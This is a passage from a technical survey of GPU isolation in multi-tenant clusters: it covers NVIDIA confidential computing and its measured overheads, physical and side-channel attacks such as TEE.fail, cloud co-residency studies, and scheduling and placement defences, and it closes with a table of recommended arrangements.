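None of these findings let the researchers read a prompt or a model's weights. The ability to interfere with commands is the most worrying, because confidential computing is meant to protect the work's integrity as well as its secrecy, but the researchers did not turn it into a working attack. They expect CUDA to encrypt the data in the last row, which tenants care about most, but could not confirm this. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommend encrypting the message headers and making transfer times less revealing.

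Confidential mode closes several other routes of attack. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it switches off the GPU's performance counters, which provided the signal for Leaky DNN and one of the NVLink attacks. It also limits the server's management controller to basic information about the GPU's health. But it does not guarantee availability, because an operator can always cut the power.

### How many GPUs a tenant gets

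In the simplest arrangement, each confidential virtual machine has one whole GPU. A server with eight GPUs can host several such tenants, but none of them can use NVLink.

For larger models, Hopper has a Protected PCIe mode, which gives all eight GPUs and four NVSwitches in a server to one virtual machine. It encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs, but not between the GPUs. That is reasonable while one tenant has the whole server, but a tenant who needs only two connected GPUs has to take all eight.

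Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic too, so several confidential tenants can share a server's NVSwitches, each in its own partition. Yin and Wang published the first tests of this arrangement, on B300 GPUs.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes its Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. A model too large for one server could run entirely inside that domain. The description does not mention dividing a protected rack between tenants.

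| Arrangement | What one tenant gets | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPU, Hopper or Blackwell | One GPU | None |
| Protected PCIe, Hopper | Eight GPUs and four NVSwitches | Not encrypted |
| Multi-GPU, Blackwell | One, two, four or eight GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Up to a rack of 72 GPUs | Protected |

NVIDIA does not always support everything the hardware can do. Its support for confidential containers in Kubernetes added the B300 in version 1.1.0, according to the *Release Notes*. Under the limits listed there for version 1.0.0, all the GPUs on a host must go to a single virtual machine if a tenant uses more than one. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* applies the same rule even to single-GPU use. An operator who wants the finer partitions that Yin and Wang tested may therefore have to manage virtual machines directly.

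### No confidential MIG instances

A confidential tenant with a small model would ideally rent one MIG instance rather than a whole GPU. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user points out that NVIDIA's first white paper on confidential computing had a diagram of several confidential tenants on one GPU. The user says the diagram seems to be missing from the newer white paper and asks whether NVIDIA currently supports this. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 patent application on confidential computing with divided processors.

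NVIDIA does not currently support confidential computing on GPUs shared through MIG or vGPU. The clearest statement is in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for recording a confidential system's configuration, which has the note "MIG not supported; vGPU not supported". The release notes from August 2025 list only modes that pass whole GPUs through to virtual machines, and so do the newer notes for confidential containers. *Behind Bars* looked for a driver that combines MIG with confidential computing and found none. A user reports in the forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing* that the GPU refused to enable MIG once confidential mode was on.

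NVIDIA's MIG product page lists "AI Security" and seven "Secure Tenants" for Blackwell GPUs, and the user in that thread wondered whether this meant confidential computing. The wording more likely refers to MIG's ordinary isolation between instances, which does not protect a tenant from the operator.

The smallest confidential unit is therefore a whole GPU. Because a confidential tenant shares the GPU with no one, there are no side channels between MIG instances, but the savings from dividing a GPU are lost too. NVIDIA advised users with very sensitive work to choose MIG or confidential computing, and they cannot combine the two. MPS does not work in confidential mode either, although NVIDIA says it may add support later.

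### What it costs

Confidential computing barely slows calculations inside the GPU. Yin and Wang, who work for Phala Network, a confidential-computing company, measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. But the same GPU lost 13 to 27% of its throughput when it served language models with vLLM's default settings.

The loss comes from the path between the virtual machine and the GPU. Normally, a program can start many small transfers at once and do other work until they finish. In confidential mode, transfers from one GPU context run one at a time, and the program has to wait for them. Sixteen streams of tiny copies were no faster than one. Large transfers to the GPU slowed from 55 GB/s to 11 GB/s, and using several processes at once raised the speed to only 34 GB/s.

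vLLM's defaults suit an ordinary GPU. To save time, vLLM copies the newest tokens back to the CPU while it prepares the next step. This overlap normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step, but in confidential mode the copies cannot overlap, and the attempt costs about 4 milliseconds. Turning it off takes one setting. In a test with 128 simultaneous requests, this raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 on an unprotected GPU. That recovered 57% of the loss.

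Yin and Wang also wrote a patch that moves the waiting to a separate thread. With 512 simultaneous requests, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without protection. The patch therefore recovered about half of the throughput lost to protection. Yin and Wang describe this as recovering up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the patched system's throughput as a share of unprotected throughput.

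Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report much lower costs for well-configured systems. They work for Confidential.ai, another company in the field, and tested a server with eight B200s. They found that each command from the CPU to the GPU, such as a kernel launch, takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. This gives

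extra time per step ≈ number of launches × 12 microseconds.

With a model of 9 billion weights, vLLM made about 185 launches per step. These launches added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, which cut throughput by a third. If a step took 20 milliseconds, the same delay would cut throughput by only 10%. Small models and fast GPUs therefore lose the most throughput. Similarly, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

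Two changes remove most of this slowdown. CUDA graphs let the CPU launch a long series of kernels with one command, and a separate thread can wait for the copies, as in Yin and Wang's patch. With an unmodified version of SGLang, another serving program, a model of 8 billion weights lost 34 to 39% of its throughput on one GPU. With the changes, a model of 72 billion weights lost about 1% in a typical test and 6.5% in the worst one. Because the models differ, these results do not directly measure the benefit of the changes. In another test, the separate thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected GPU.

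Encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs adds overhead that software cannot remove. It reduced bandwidth by 11 to 18%, and small transfers took about four times as long to arrive. With 2,048-token answers, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights lost 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With 256-token answers, it lost about 14%, because prefill, which sends the most data between GPUs, took up more of the total time. Training steps on eight GPUs took 11 to 13% longer, or 24% longer with 8-bit numbers.

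The two companies' results are more consistent than they first appear. The losses of 13 to 27% and 30 to 40% come from software that waits for encrypted transfers at every step, while the losses of 1 to 3% come from software that mostly avoids this. When Yin and Wang turned off the overlap, their confidential system was also within about 1% of an unprotected one with the same setting. But it was still 9% slower than an unprotected system with the fastest setting, which is the fairer comparison for an operator who would otherwise use that setting.

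Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to kernel launches, but Yin and Wang found that launches did not explain it on their machine. They traced nearly all of it to small copies that first had to reserve new memory. However, changing the software to reuse memory did not make it faster, so those copies may only have been waiting behind other transfers.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Anonym, part of Mozilla, tested two models on Google Cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of the confidential throughput. Measured against the unprotected GPU, as in the other studies, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. They did not measure which steps took the extra time, but the losses are in the range that Yin and Wang found with default settings.

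NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed for confidential computing on a B300, based on its own test with patched software. Across the test's 14 combinations of load and prompt length, speed losses ranged from 1.0% to 7.5% and averaged about 4%, and only two combinations reached 98%.

| Study | GPU | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | B300 | vLLM, default settings | 13–27% |
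| Yin and Wang | B300 | vLLM, overlap off | 9%, or 1% against an unprotected GPU with the same setting |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | SGLang, unmodified | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | SGLang, patched | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | SGLang, patched, long answers | 1.5–3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | SGLang, patched | 1–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Not tuned for confidential mode, as far as reported | 15–17.5% |

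All the results for tuned software come from companies that sell confidential computing or benefit from its spread, and many of Yin and Wang's figures are based on single runs. Still, the results are consistent about what slows the system down, and enough of the patches is public for an operator to try them. An operator that hasn't tested its own software would be safer planning for a performance loss of 15 to 40% than for NVIDIA's 2%.

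Confidential mode most slows services that keep moving data on and off the GPU. When Yin and Wang reloaded saved KV caches from host memory, it raised the time to the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, but turning off the overlap brought this down to 413. Loading a 59 GiB model in confidential mode took 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one that used several GPU contexts in parallel. Systems such as Aegaeon, which use fewer GPUs by constantly swapping models and KV caches, would need similar changes to run efficiently in confidential mode.

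Confidential mode also hinders models that span several servers, because it blocks the direct transfers that network cards normally make to and from GPU memory. Data has to pass through the CPU at both ends instead. A newer standard, TDISP, would let a GPU exchange data directly with the protected virtual machine, with encryption built into the link. Blackwell GPUs are designed for it, but both companies reported in mid-2026 that the software they used did not yet offer it.

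### Fabric software outside attestation

On a B300 server, a tenant can verify its virtual machine, the state of each GPU and whether its NVLink connections appear healthy, but not the software that set up those connections. Yin and Wang point out that the tenant's evidence omits the Fabric Manager program, its settings and the routing tables in the NVSwitches. An attacker who altered them could produce a partition that passes every check the tenant can make.

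NVLink encryption should limit the harm that an attacker who controls the Fabric Manager could do to a confidential tenant. If a switch sent the tenant's data to the wrong GPU, the data would be encrypted and that GPU should not have the key. The attacker could still cut connections or observe how much data moves between GPUs. Nobody has published a test of what such an attacker could do.

Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that can be attested, and having it sign the routing tables. For now, a tenant with a single GPU has to take less on trust than a tenant with several.

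### Attacks on the CPU and its memory

A confidential GPU is only as safe as the virtual machine that controls it, because that machine holds the keys and handles the data before encryption. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies of security flaws in AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines. Some let a malicious hypervisor run the tenant's program one instruction at a time and infer secrets from its behaviour. CPU makers have to fix such flaws with firmware updates, so a tenant should check the attestation evidence to confirm that the operator has installed them.

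Side channels between tenants may also be possible. Confidential mode sends CPU–GPU traffic through staging buffers in host memory, which causes the delays that Song and colleagues measured. They did not measure these delays between virtual machines.

The strongest physical attack so far is *TEE.fail*, which academic researchers published in October 2025. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's CPU and its DDR5 memory and records the encrypted data passing through. The CPU always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so repeated values are recognisable. The researchers used these patterns to recover secret keys, including the one an Intel server uses to sign its attestation evidence. An attacker with that key can forge evidence that an unprotected virtual machine is protected, and the researchers showed that this also undermines the protection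 of work on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Its white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", but one of its stated goals is to stop devices inserted into the PCIe or DDR memory connections from leaking data. TEE.fail uses such a device on the DDR connection.

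This attack requires opening the server, so the operator can carry it out, as can a technician or a government with access to the building, but a co-tenant or a remote intruder cannot. Confidential computing is therefore good protection against a hacked hypervisor or a curious administrator, but tenants who distrust the people who run the data centre also need guarantees about its physical security.

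### Use by AI companies

AI companies want confidential computing so that they can run their models on other organisations' hardware without handing over the weights. NVIDIA offers a version called Confidential Bare-Metal for this purpose. With it, the AI company controls and verifies a dedicated server, and the data centre's owner stays outside the protected area.

NVIDIA names several users. SpaceXAI and Dell use confidential Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary model weights on customers' own premises, and the speech company Deepgram does something similar with voice models. Apple plans to use NVIDIA's confidential GPUs to expand Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's main concern is protecting users' data rather than preventing the theft of a model.

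These examples come from NVIDIA's marketing, which does not give the number of GPUs involved or the share of requests they handle. They are also about keeping the hardware's owner out, not sharing a GPU between customers. The lack of confidential MIG instances matters little to an AI company that already fills whole servers, but it matters more to the hospital with a small model. The hospital has to choose between a cheap share of a GPU, where the operator can read its data, and a protected GPU that it may leave mostly idle.

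## Scheduling when tenants must be kept apart

Most attacks on shared GPUs work only if the attacker's program runs on the victim's GPU or host. This is called co-residency, and whether it happens depends on the scheduler. Researchers have repeatedly managed to run programs on the same host as a chosen victim in public clouds, but only with ordinary CPU services. Nobody seems to have measured how often an attacker would achieve co-residency on shared GPUs.

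### How an attacker reaches a chosen victim

A cloud customer cannot choose which tenants share its hardware, but an attacker can start many instances (virtual machines or containers), test which ones share hardware with the victim, and shut down the rest. Providers keep their placement rules secret, though an attacker can learn a lot about them by observing where its own instances are placed.

In *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015) tested whether an attacker could get onto the same machine as a victim at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, using their own accounts for both roles. The effect of launch timing differed between clouds. On Microsoft's cloud, the attacker did best by launching at the same moment as the victim, while at Amazon instances launched together never shared a machine. On Heroku, a service that runs customers'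 web applications, a simple attempt succeeded six times out of ten and cost nothing.

The attacker also has to find out whether it shares a machine with the victim. Varadarajan and colleagues overloaded the memory of the attacker's machine and timed a website that the victim was running. When the two shared a machine, the website's average response time rose from 4.7 to 10.6 milliseconds. The slowdown shrank as the victim added web servers, and with nine it was too small to be useful. A similar test might work on a shared GPU. When Fu and colleagues spied on an AI agent, their measurements tripled its median response time, which anyone using the agent could have noticed.

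*Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) studied Google Cloud Run, which starts customers' containers on demand. Google gave each account a preferred set of hosts, so an attacker who simply launched 4,800 instances shared no host with the victim in four of six combinations of data centre and victim account. However, Google moved busy services onto extra hosts, which the attacker could trigger by creating artificial demand. In a data centre with at least 1,702 hosts, the attacker had instances on 904 of them at once for about $23. Google classed the finding as an abuse risk.

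Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, did much the same on Azure Functions, Microsoft's service for running short programs on demand. Their attacker reached an average of 230 machines per attempt.

| Study | Service | Attacker's best result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varadarajan and colleagues | Virtual machines at Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Met at least one of 30 victim instances in every run, using 30 of its own | Up to $8 per run |
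| Zhao and colleagues | Google Cloud Run | Always met at least one victim instance, and met 61–100% of them | About $23 |
| Shao and colleagues | Azure Functions | Met the victim in five of five attempts | Under $25 for all experiments |

Cloud vendors still doubt that attackers can leak information from one tenant to another in practice, according to *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025). The paper demonstrates such an attack on Cloud Run, which makes that doubt harder to defend for CPU services.

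The doubt is more reasonable for GPUs. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker already shares the victim's GPU, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues assume the same, based on the CPU studies. Zhang and colleagues created both of their virtual machines inside one rented instance. A region has fewer GPUs than CPUs to search, which could help an attacker, but each attempt costs more. Jin and colleagues also point out that providers put far fewer tenants on a GPU than on a CPU, so an attacker who manages to share the victim's GPU faces less noise.

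### The odds under random placement

Suppose a scheduler places every new instance at random on one of N GPUs. One instance misses the victim's GPU with probability 1 − 1/N, so the chance that at least one of k instances lands on it is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^k.

With 1,000 GPUs, the chances are:

| Attacker's instances | Chance of meeting the victim |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
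| 3,000 | 95% |

If the victim has v instances on separate GPUs, v/N replaces 1/N in the formula. With N = 1,000, an attacker with 100 instances has a 63% chance of sharing a GPU with at least one of ten victim instances. Varadarajan and colleagues compared real clouds against this version of the formula, assuming 1,000 machines. For 30 attacker instances and 30 victim instances, the formula gives a 60% chance, but their attacker succeeded every time.

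Real schedulers depart from the model in several ways:

- **Number of candidates.** N is the number of GPUs that could host the attacker's instance, not the number in the data centre. If the victim's region has only 100 GPUs of the right type, 100 instances give a 63% chance instead of 10%. In smaller regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, ten attacking instances met at least one of ten victim instances in every run, provided the attacker launched after the victim.
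- **Packing.** A scheduler that fills partly used GPUs first sends newcomers to tenants who have room beside them. If only 50 GPUs have room and the victim's is one of them, an attacker who makes 100 separate attempts has an 87% chance. If the victim's GPU is full, the chance is zero.
- **Spreading.** Some schedulers put a customer's instances on different machines. An attacker with 1,000 simultaneous instances would then cover all 1,000 GPUs and be certain to meet the victim.
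- **Preferred hosts.** If each account keeps returning to the same hosts, launching more instances from one account may not help at all.

Random placement is therefore a weak defence. It prevents an attacker from predicting where the victim will be, but a larger budget always improves the odds of being placed with the victim. In simulations, Shao and colleagues found that all the strategies they tried against a random scheduler worked about equally well, so the attacker did not need to study the scheduler first.

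### What separation costs

If twelve tenants each need 0.4 of a GPU, at most two can share one. The operator could give every tenant its own GPU, pair tenants freely, or sort them into trust groups of five, four and three and pair them only within a group.

| Rule | GPUs needed | Average use |
|---|---|---|
| One tenant per GPU | 12 | 40% |
| Pairs within trust groups | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 69% |
| Any pair | 6 | 80% |

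Full separation doubles the hardware, while trust groups add one GPU. The extra GPU comes from the groups of five and three, which each leave one tenant without a partner. In general, the operator needs

(number of tenants + number of groups with an odd size) ÷ 2

Three trust groups of four would need only six GPUs, the same as free pairing, but twelve groups of one would need twelve. The number of extra GPUs depends on how many groups there are, and a large cluster with a few big groups would need very few. At Sheinberg and colleagues' price for a Blackwell GPU, full separation would cost an extra $180,000 to $240,000 in this example.

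The example leaves out changes over time. As tenants come and go, one group may have a half-empty GPU while another group's job is waiting. An operator who keeps the groups strictly separate therefore needs some spare capacity in each.

### Dedicated hardware

Giving a tenant a dedicated GPU rules out on-chip side channels and GPU memory Rowhammer attacks between tenants, but the tenant may still share the rest of the host. A tenant with a dedicated host shares only the network, the fabric and the operator's management systems.

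The extra cost of a dedicated host depends on how much of the hardware the tenant would use. Shao and colleagues estimated the monthly cost of a small CPU service that handles 30 million requests a year. On AWS, it was $17 on shared machines and at least $323 on a dedicated host, or 19 times as much. On Azure, it was $33 and $444, or 13 times as much. These ratios are high because the service would leave a whole server almost idle. A model that already fills every GPU in a server would cost little more on a dedicated host.

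### Trust groups

Trust groups suit a company whose departments share a cluster. The operator can label each department's jobs and use Kubernetes taints to reserve GPUs for each group. If one department's program is compromised, perhaps by a tampered library, it can spy only on other programs in its group.

A public cloud provider has little basis for deciding which customers trust one another, so the safest policy is to let only jobs from the same customer share a GPU. Some researchers have tried to go further by estimating how dangerous each customer is. *Secure Resource Management in Cloud Computing* (2025) describes virtual machine schedulers that profile customers' behaviour, or that rate each machine's risk using a public database of software flaws. *Defending against Co-residence Attack in Energy-Efficient Cloud* (2022) argues that classifying customers from past data often takes a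 lot of computation and requires prior knowledge of each request. A new attacker also has no history to judge.

*LLMs in Cloud* (2026) notes that a defective compute unit can silently corrupt the work of several tenants who share it, even if all of them are honest.

No published GPU scheduler appears to place tenants according to trust or the risk of leaks. Zambianco and colleagues give security as a reason for isolating tenants, but their scheduler optimises fragmentation and the number of jobs it accepts. *AEGIS* (2025) decides when different users' training jobs should share a GPU by considering whether the jobs are compatible and how much they slow each other down. TLB-pilot comes closer because, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), it accounts for last-level TLB isolation when assigning kernels to separate groups of SMs. However, it only divides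 work within one GPU and does not decide which tenants should share that GPU.

The nearest example in use comes from confidential computing. Yin and Wang describe how the software dstack activates an NVSwitch partition for one tenant, starts a protected virtual machine with that partition's GPUs, and checks the fabric's state before the machine boots. Ordinary schedulers could also make isolation a condition for starting a job. Because the partitions have fixed sizes, some GPUs can go unused.

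### Sticky placement

Sticky placement returns a tenant to hardware it has used before. In one such method, Previously-Selected-Servers-First, each server records the users it has hosted, and those users' new virtual machines are preferentially placed there. A related method favours placing users with others who have already shared a server with them. Both methods reduce the number of new tenants that a tenant shares servers with over time, so an attacker gains less from repeatedly launching virtual machines.

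Shao and colleagues designed a scheduler called Double-Dip on this principle. It puts a user's new job on a server where that user is already active, if there is room. Otherwise, it chooses the server with the fewest different users. They simulated 100 servers and compared Double-Dip with a scheduler modelled on Google Cloud Run:

| Attackers | Success against Double-Dip | Success against the Google-like scheduler |
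|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 50% |
| 10 | 12% | 78% |
| 20 | 20% | 100% |
| 50 | 31% | 100% |

Performance fell only slightly. In the largest test, on a real cluster of 50 machines, the share of jobs that landed on a machine already prepared for them differed by only 0.39% between the two schedulers. The difference was larger in smaller tests. These results are encouraging, but the attacks were simulated and the jobs ran on CPUs. An attacker who studied Double-Dip might also find a better strategy, as happened with Google's preferred hosts.

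Returning a GPU tenant to the same host could also save time, because the tenant's model weights may still be in host memory. But it keeps an attacker on the same physical GPU, as Lin and colleagues' four-day attack on error correction requires.

### Limits on new placements

An attacker whose instance isn't placed on the victim's GPU can shut it down and try again. The provider can slow this down by limiting how many new placements an account gets per day, or by returning a restarted instance to its old GPU. If an account gets ten random placements a day among 1,000 GPUs, an attacker with one account needs 69 days for a 50% chance of sharing a GPU with a particular victim. An attacker with ten accounts needs a week, so the daily limit works only if accounts are hard to create. The limit also inconveniences honest customers whose demand rises suddenly.

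Regularly moving tenants between servers can separate an attacker from its victim, but the effect on co-residency depends on where tenants can go. *Repttack* (2021) reports that, in simulation, frequent moves reduced co-residency when every server in the cluster was a possible destination. When the scheduler chose from a shortlist of suitable servers, frequent moves increased co-residency because attacker and victim kept landing on the same few machines.

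GPU jobs are closer to the shortlist case, because they need a particular GPU model and often a free instance of a particular size. Moving them also disrupts them, and live migration does not work with passthrough. Operators should probably move a GPU tenant only for a specific reason, such as a suspected attack.

### Clearing between tenants

Clearing protects a tenant from whoever uses the GPU next, but not from those using it at the same time. The time lost depends on how often the GPU changes hands, which the scheduler can control. Suppose clearing and checking take one minute and each job runs for ten. If every job belongs to a different tenant, clearing and checking take up 9% of the GPU's time. If the scheduler runs six of one tenant's jobs in a row, this falls to 1.6%, but other tenants wait up to an hour. On a B300 server, ending one partition and starting another takes 20 to 40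 seconds before any other checks, so a minute is a realistic order of magnitude for whole GPUs. For tenants who take turns of a few milliseconds, clearing has to happen in the hardware or driver, and padding the turns would add idle time.

### Separate pools for sensitive weights

A company that serves a proprietary model can keep it in a pool of servers that never run outsiders' programs. Jain and colleagues explain that serving needs this separation more than training does, because during training the weights change constantly and stay in a few closely managed clusters. Once the model is in service, identical copies sit in GPU memory for long periods, often in data centres that belong to someone else. An attacker then has plenty of time to steal the weights, and a copy from any site is equally valuable.

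A separate pool of GPUs removes hostile co-tenants and so blocks the Rowhammer and driver attacks that start from a rented share of a GPU. But Jain and colleagues point out that a compromised virtual machine can reach a serving host over a shared management network, even when the two are on different hardware. The pool therefore also needs its own management network and administrator accounts, and its own fabric control where the hardware allows it.

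The main drawback is that the operator cannot lend out idle capacity. At Alibaba, interruptible jobs raised the share of GPU capacity in use from 68% to 93%. A company with a closed pool loses that gain unless it has enough low-priority work of its own. A large AI company usually has such work, for example testing its models, but a small one may have to pay for GPUs that sit idle at night.

### What cloud providers sell

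Several cloud providers rent out parts of a GPU. Jin and colleagues list Microsoft Azure's NVadsA10 v5 series, Alibaba Cloud's vgn and sgn series, Tencent Cloud's GNV4v instances and Vultr's shared GPUs, all based on NVIDIA's vGPU. One Azure size gives a customer a third of an A10, so two other customers can use the same chip.

AWS and Azure sell dedicated hosts as a separate, more expensive product. This implies that an ordinary virtual machine may share its server with other customers, even when the customer has a GPU to itself. NVIDIA, which makes the chip, says that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, but a customer would need the same commitment from the cloud provider.

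Customers cannot infer from these products what a provider guarantees by default. A customer with sensitive data should get written answers about who else can use the GPU, the host and its links, and how the provider clears a GPU between customers. The customer should also ask whether error correction is on, since Lin and colleagues found it off by default at two clouds.

### Choosing an arrangement

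The table lists a suggested minimum arrangement for each situation. These suggestions are judgements based on the published attacks, because nobody has tested the combinations against one another. "Sensitive" data includes private prompts and cryptographic keys. A tenant that does not trust the operator should add confidential computing, which requires at least a whole GPU.

| Who shares the cluster | What needs protecting | Model size | Minimum arrangement | Main remaining risk |
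|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team | Nothing sensitive | Part of a GPU | Time-slicing or MPS, with memory limits | One program slows or crashes the others |
| Teams in one company | Nothing sensitive | Part of a GPU | MIG, with free pairing | Flaws in the shared driver |
| Teams in one company | Sensitive data | Part of a GPU | MIG within trust groups, clearing between groups | Leaks and driver flaws within a group |
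| Unrelated customers | Nothing sensitive | Part of a GPU | MIG-backed vGPU, with sticky placement | Timing leaks and flaws in the vGPU manager |
| Unrelated customers | Sensitive data | Part of a GPU | A whole GPU in a separate virtual machine | Leaks through the host, and much idle capacity |
| Unrelated customers | Nothing sensitive | One or more whole GPUs | Whole GPUs, a separate NVSwitch partition if linked, clearing between tenants | Errors in the fabric software |
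| Unrelated customers | Sensitive data | One or more whole GPUs | A dedicated host | Flaws in the operator's management systems |
| Any | Proprietary weights | Less than a server | A dedicated host in a separate pool | Stolen credentials, and much idle capacity |
| Any | Proprietary weights | One or more servers | A separate pool with its own management network and accounts | Stolen credentials and insiders |
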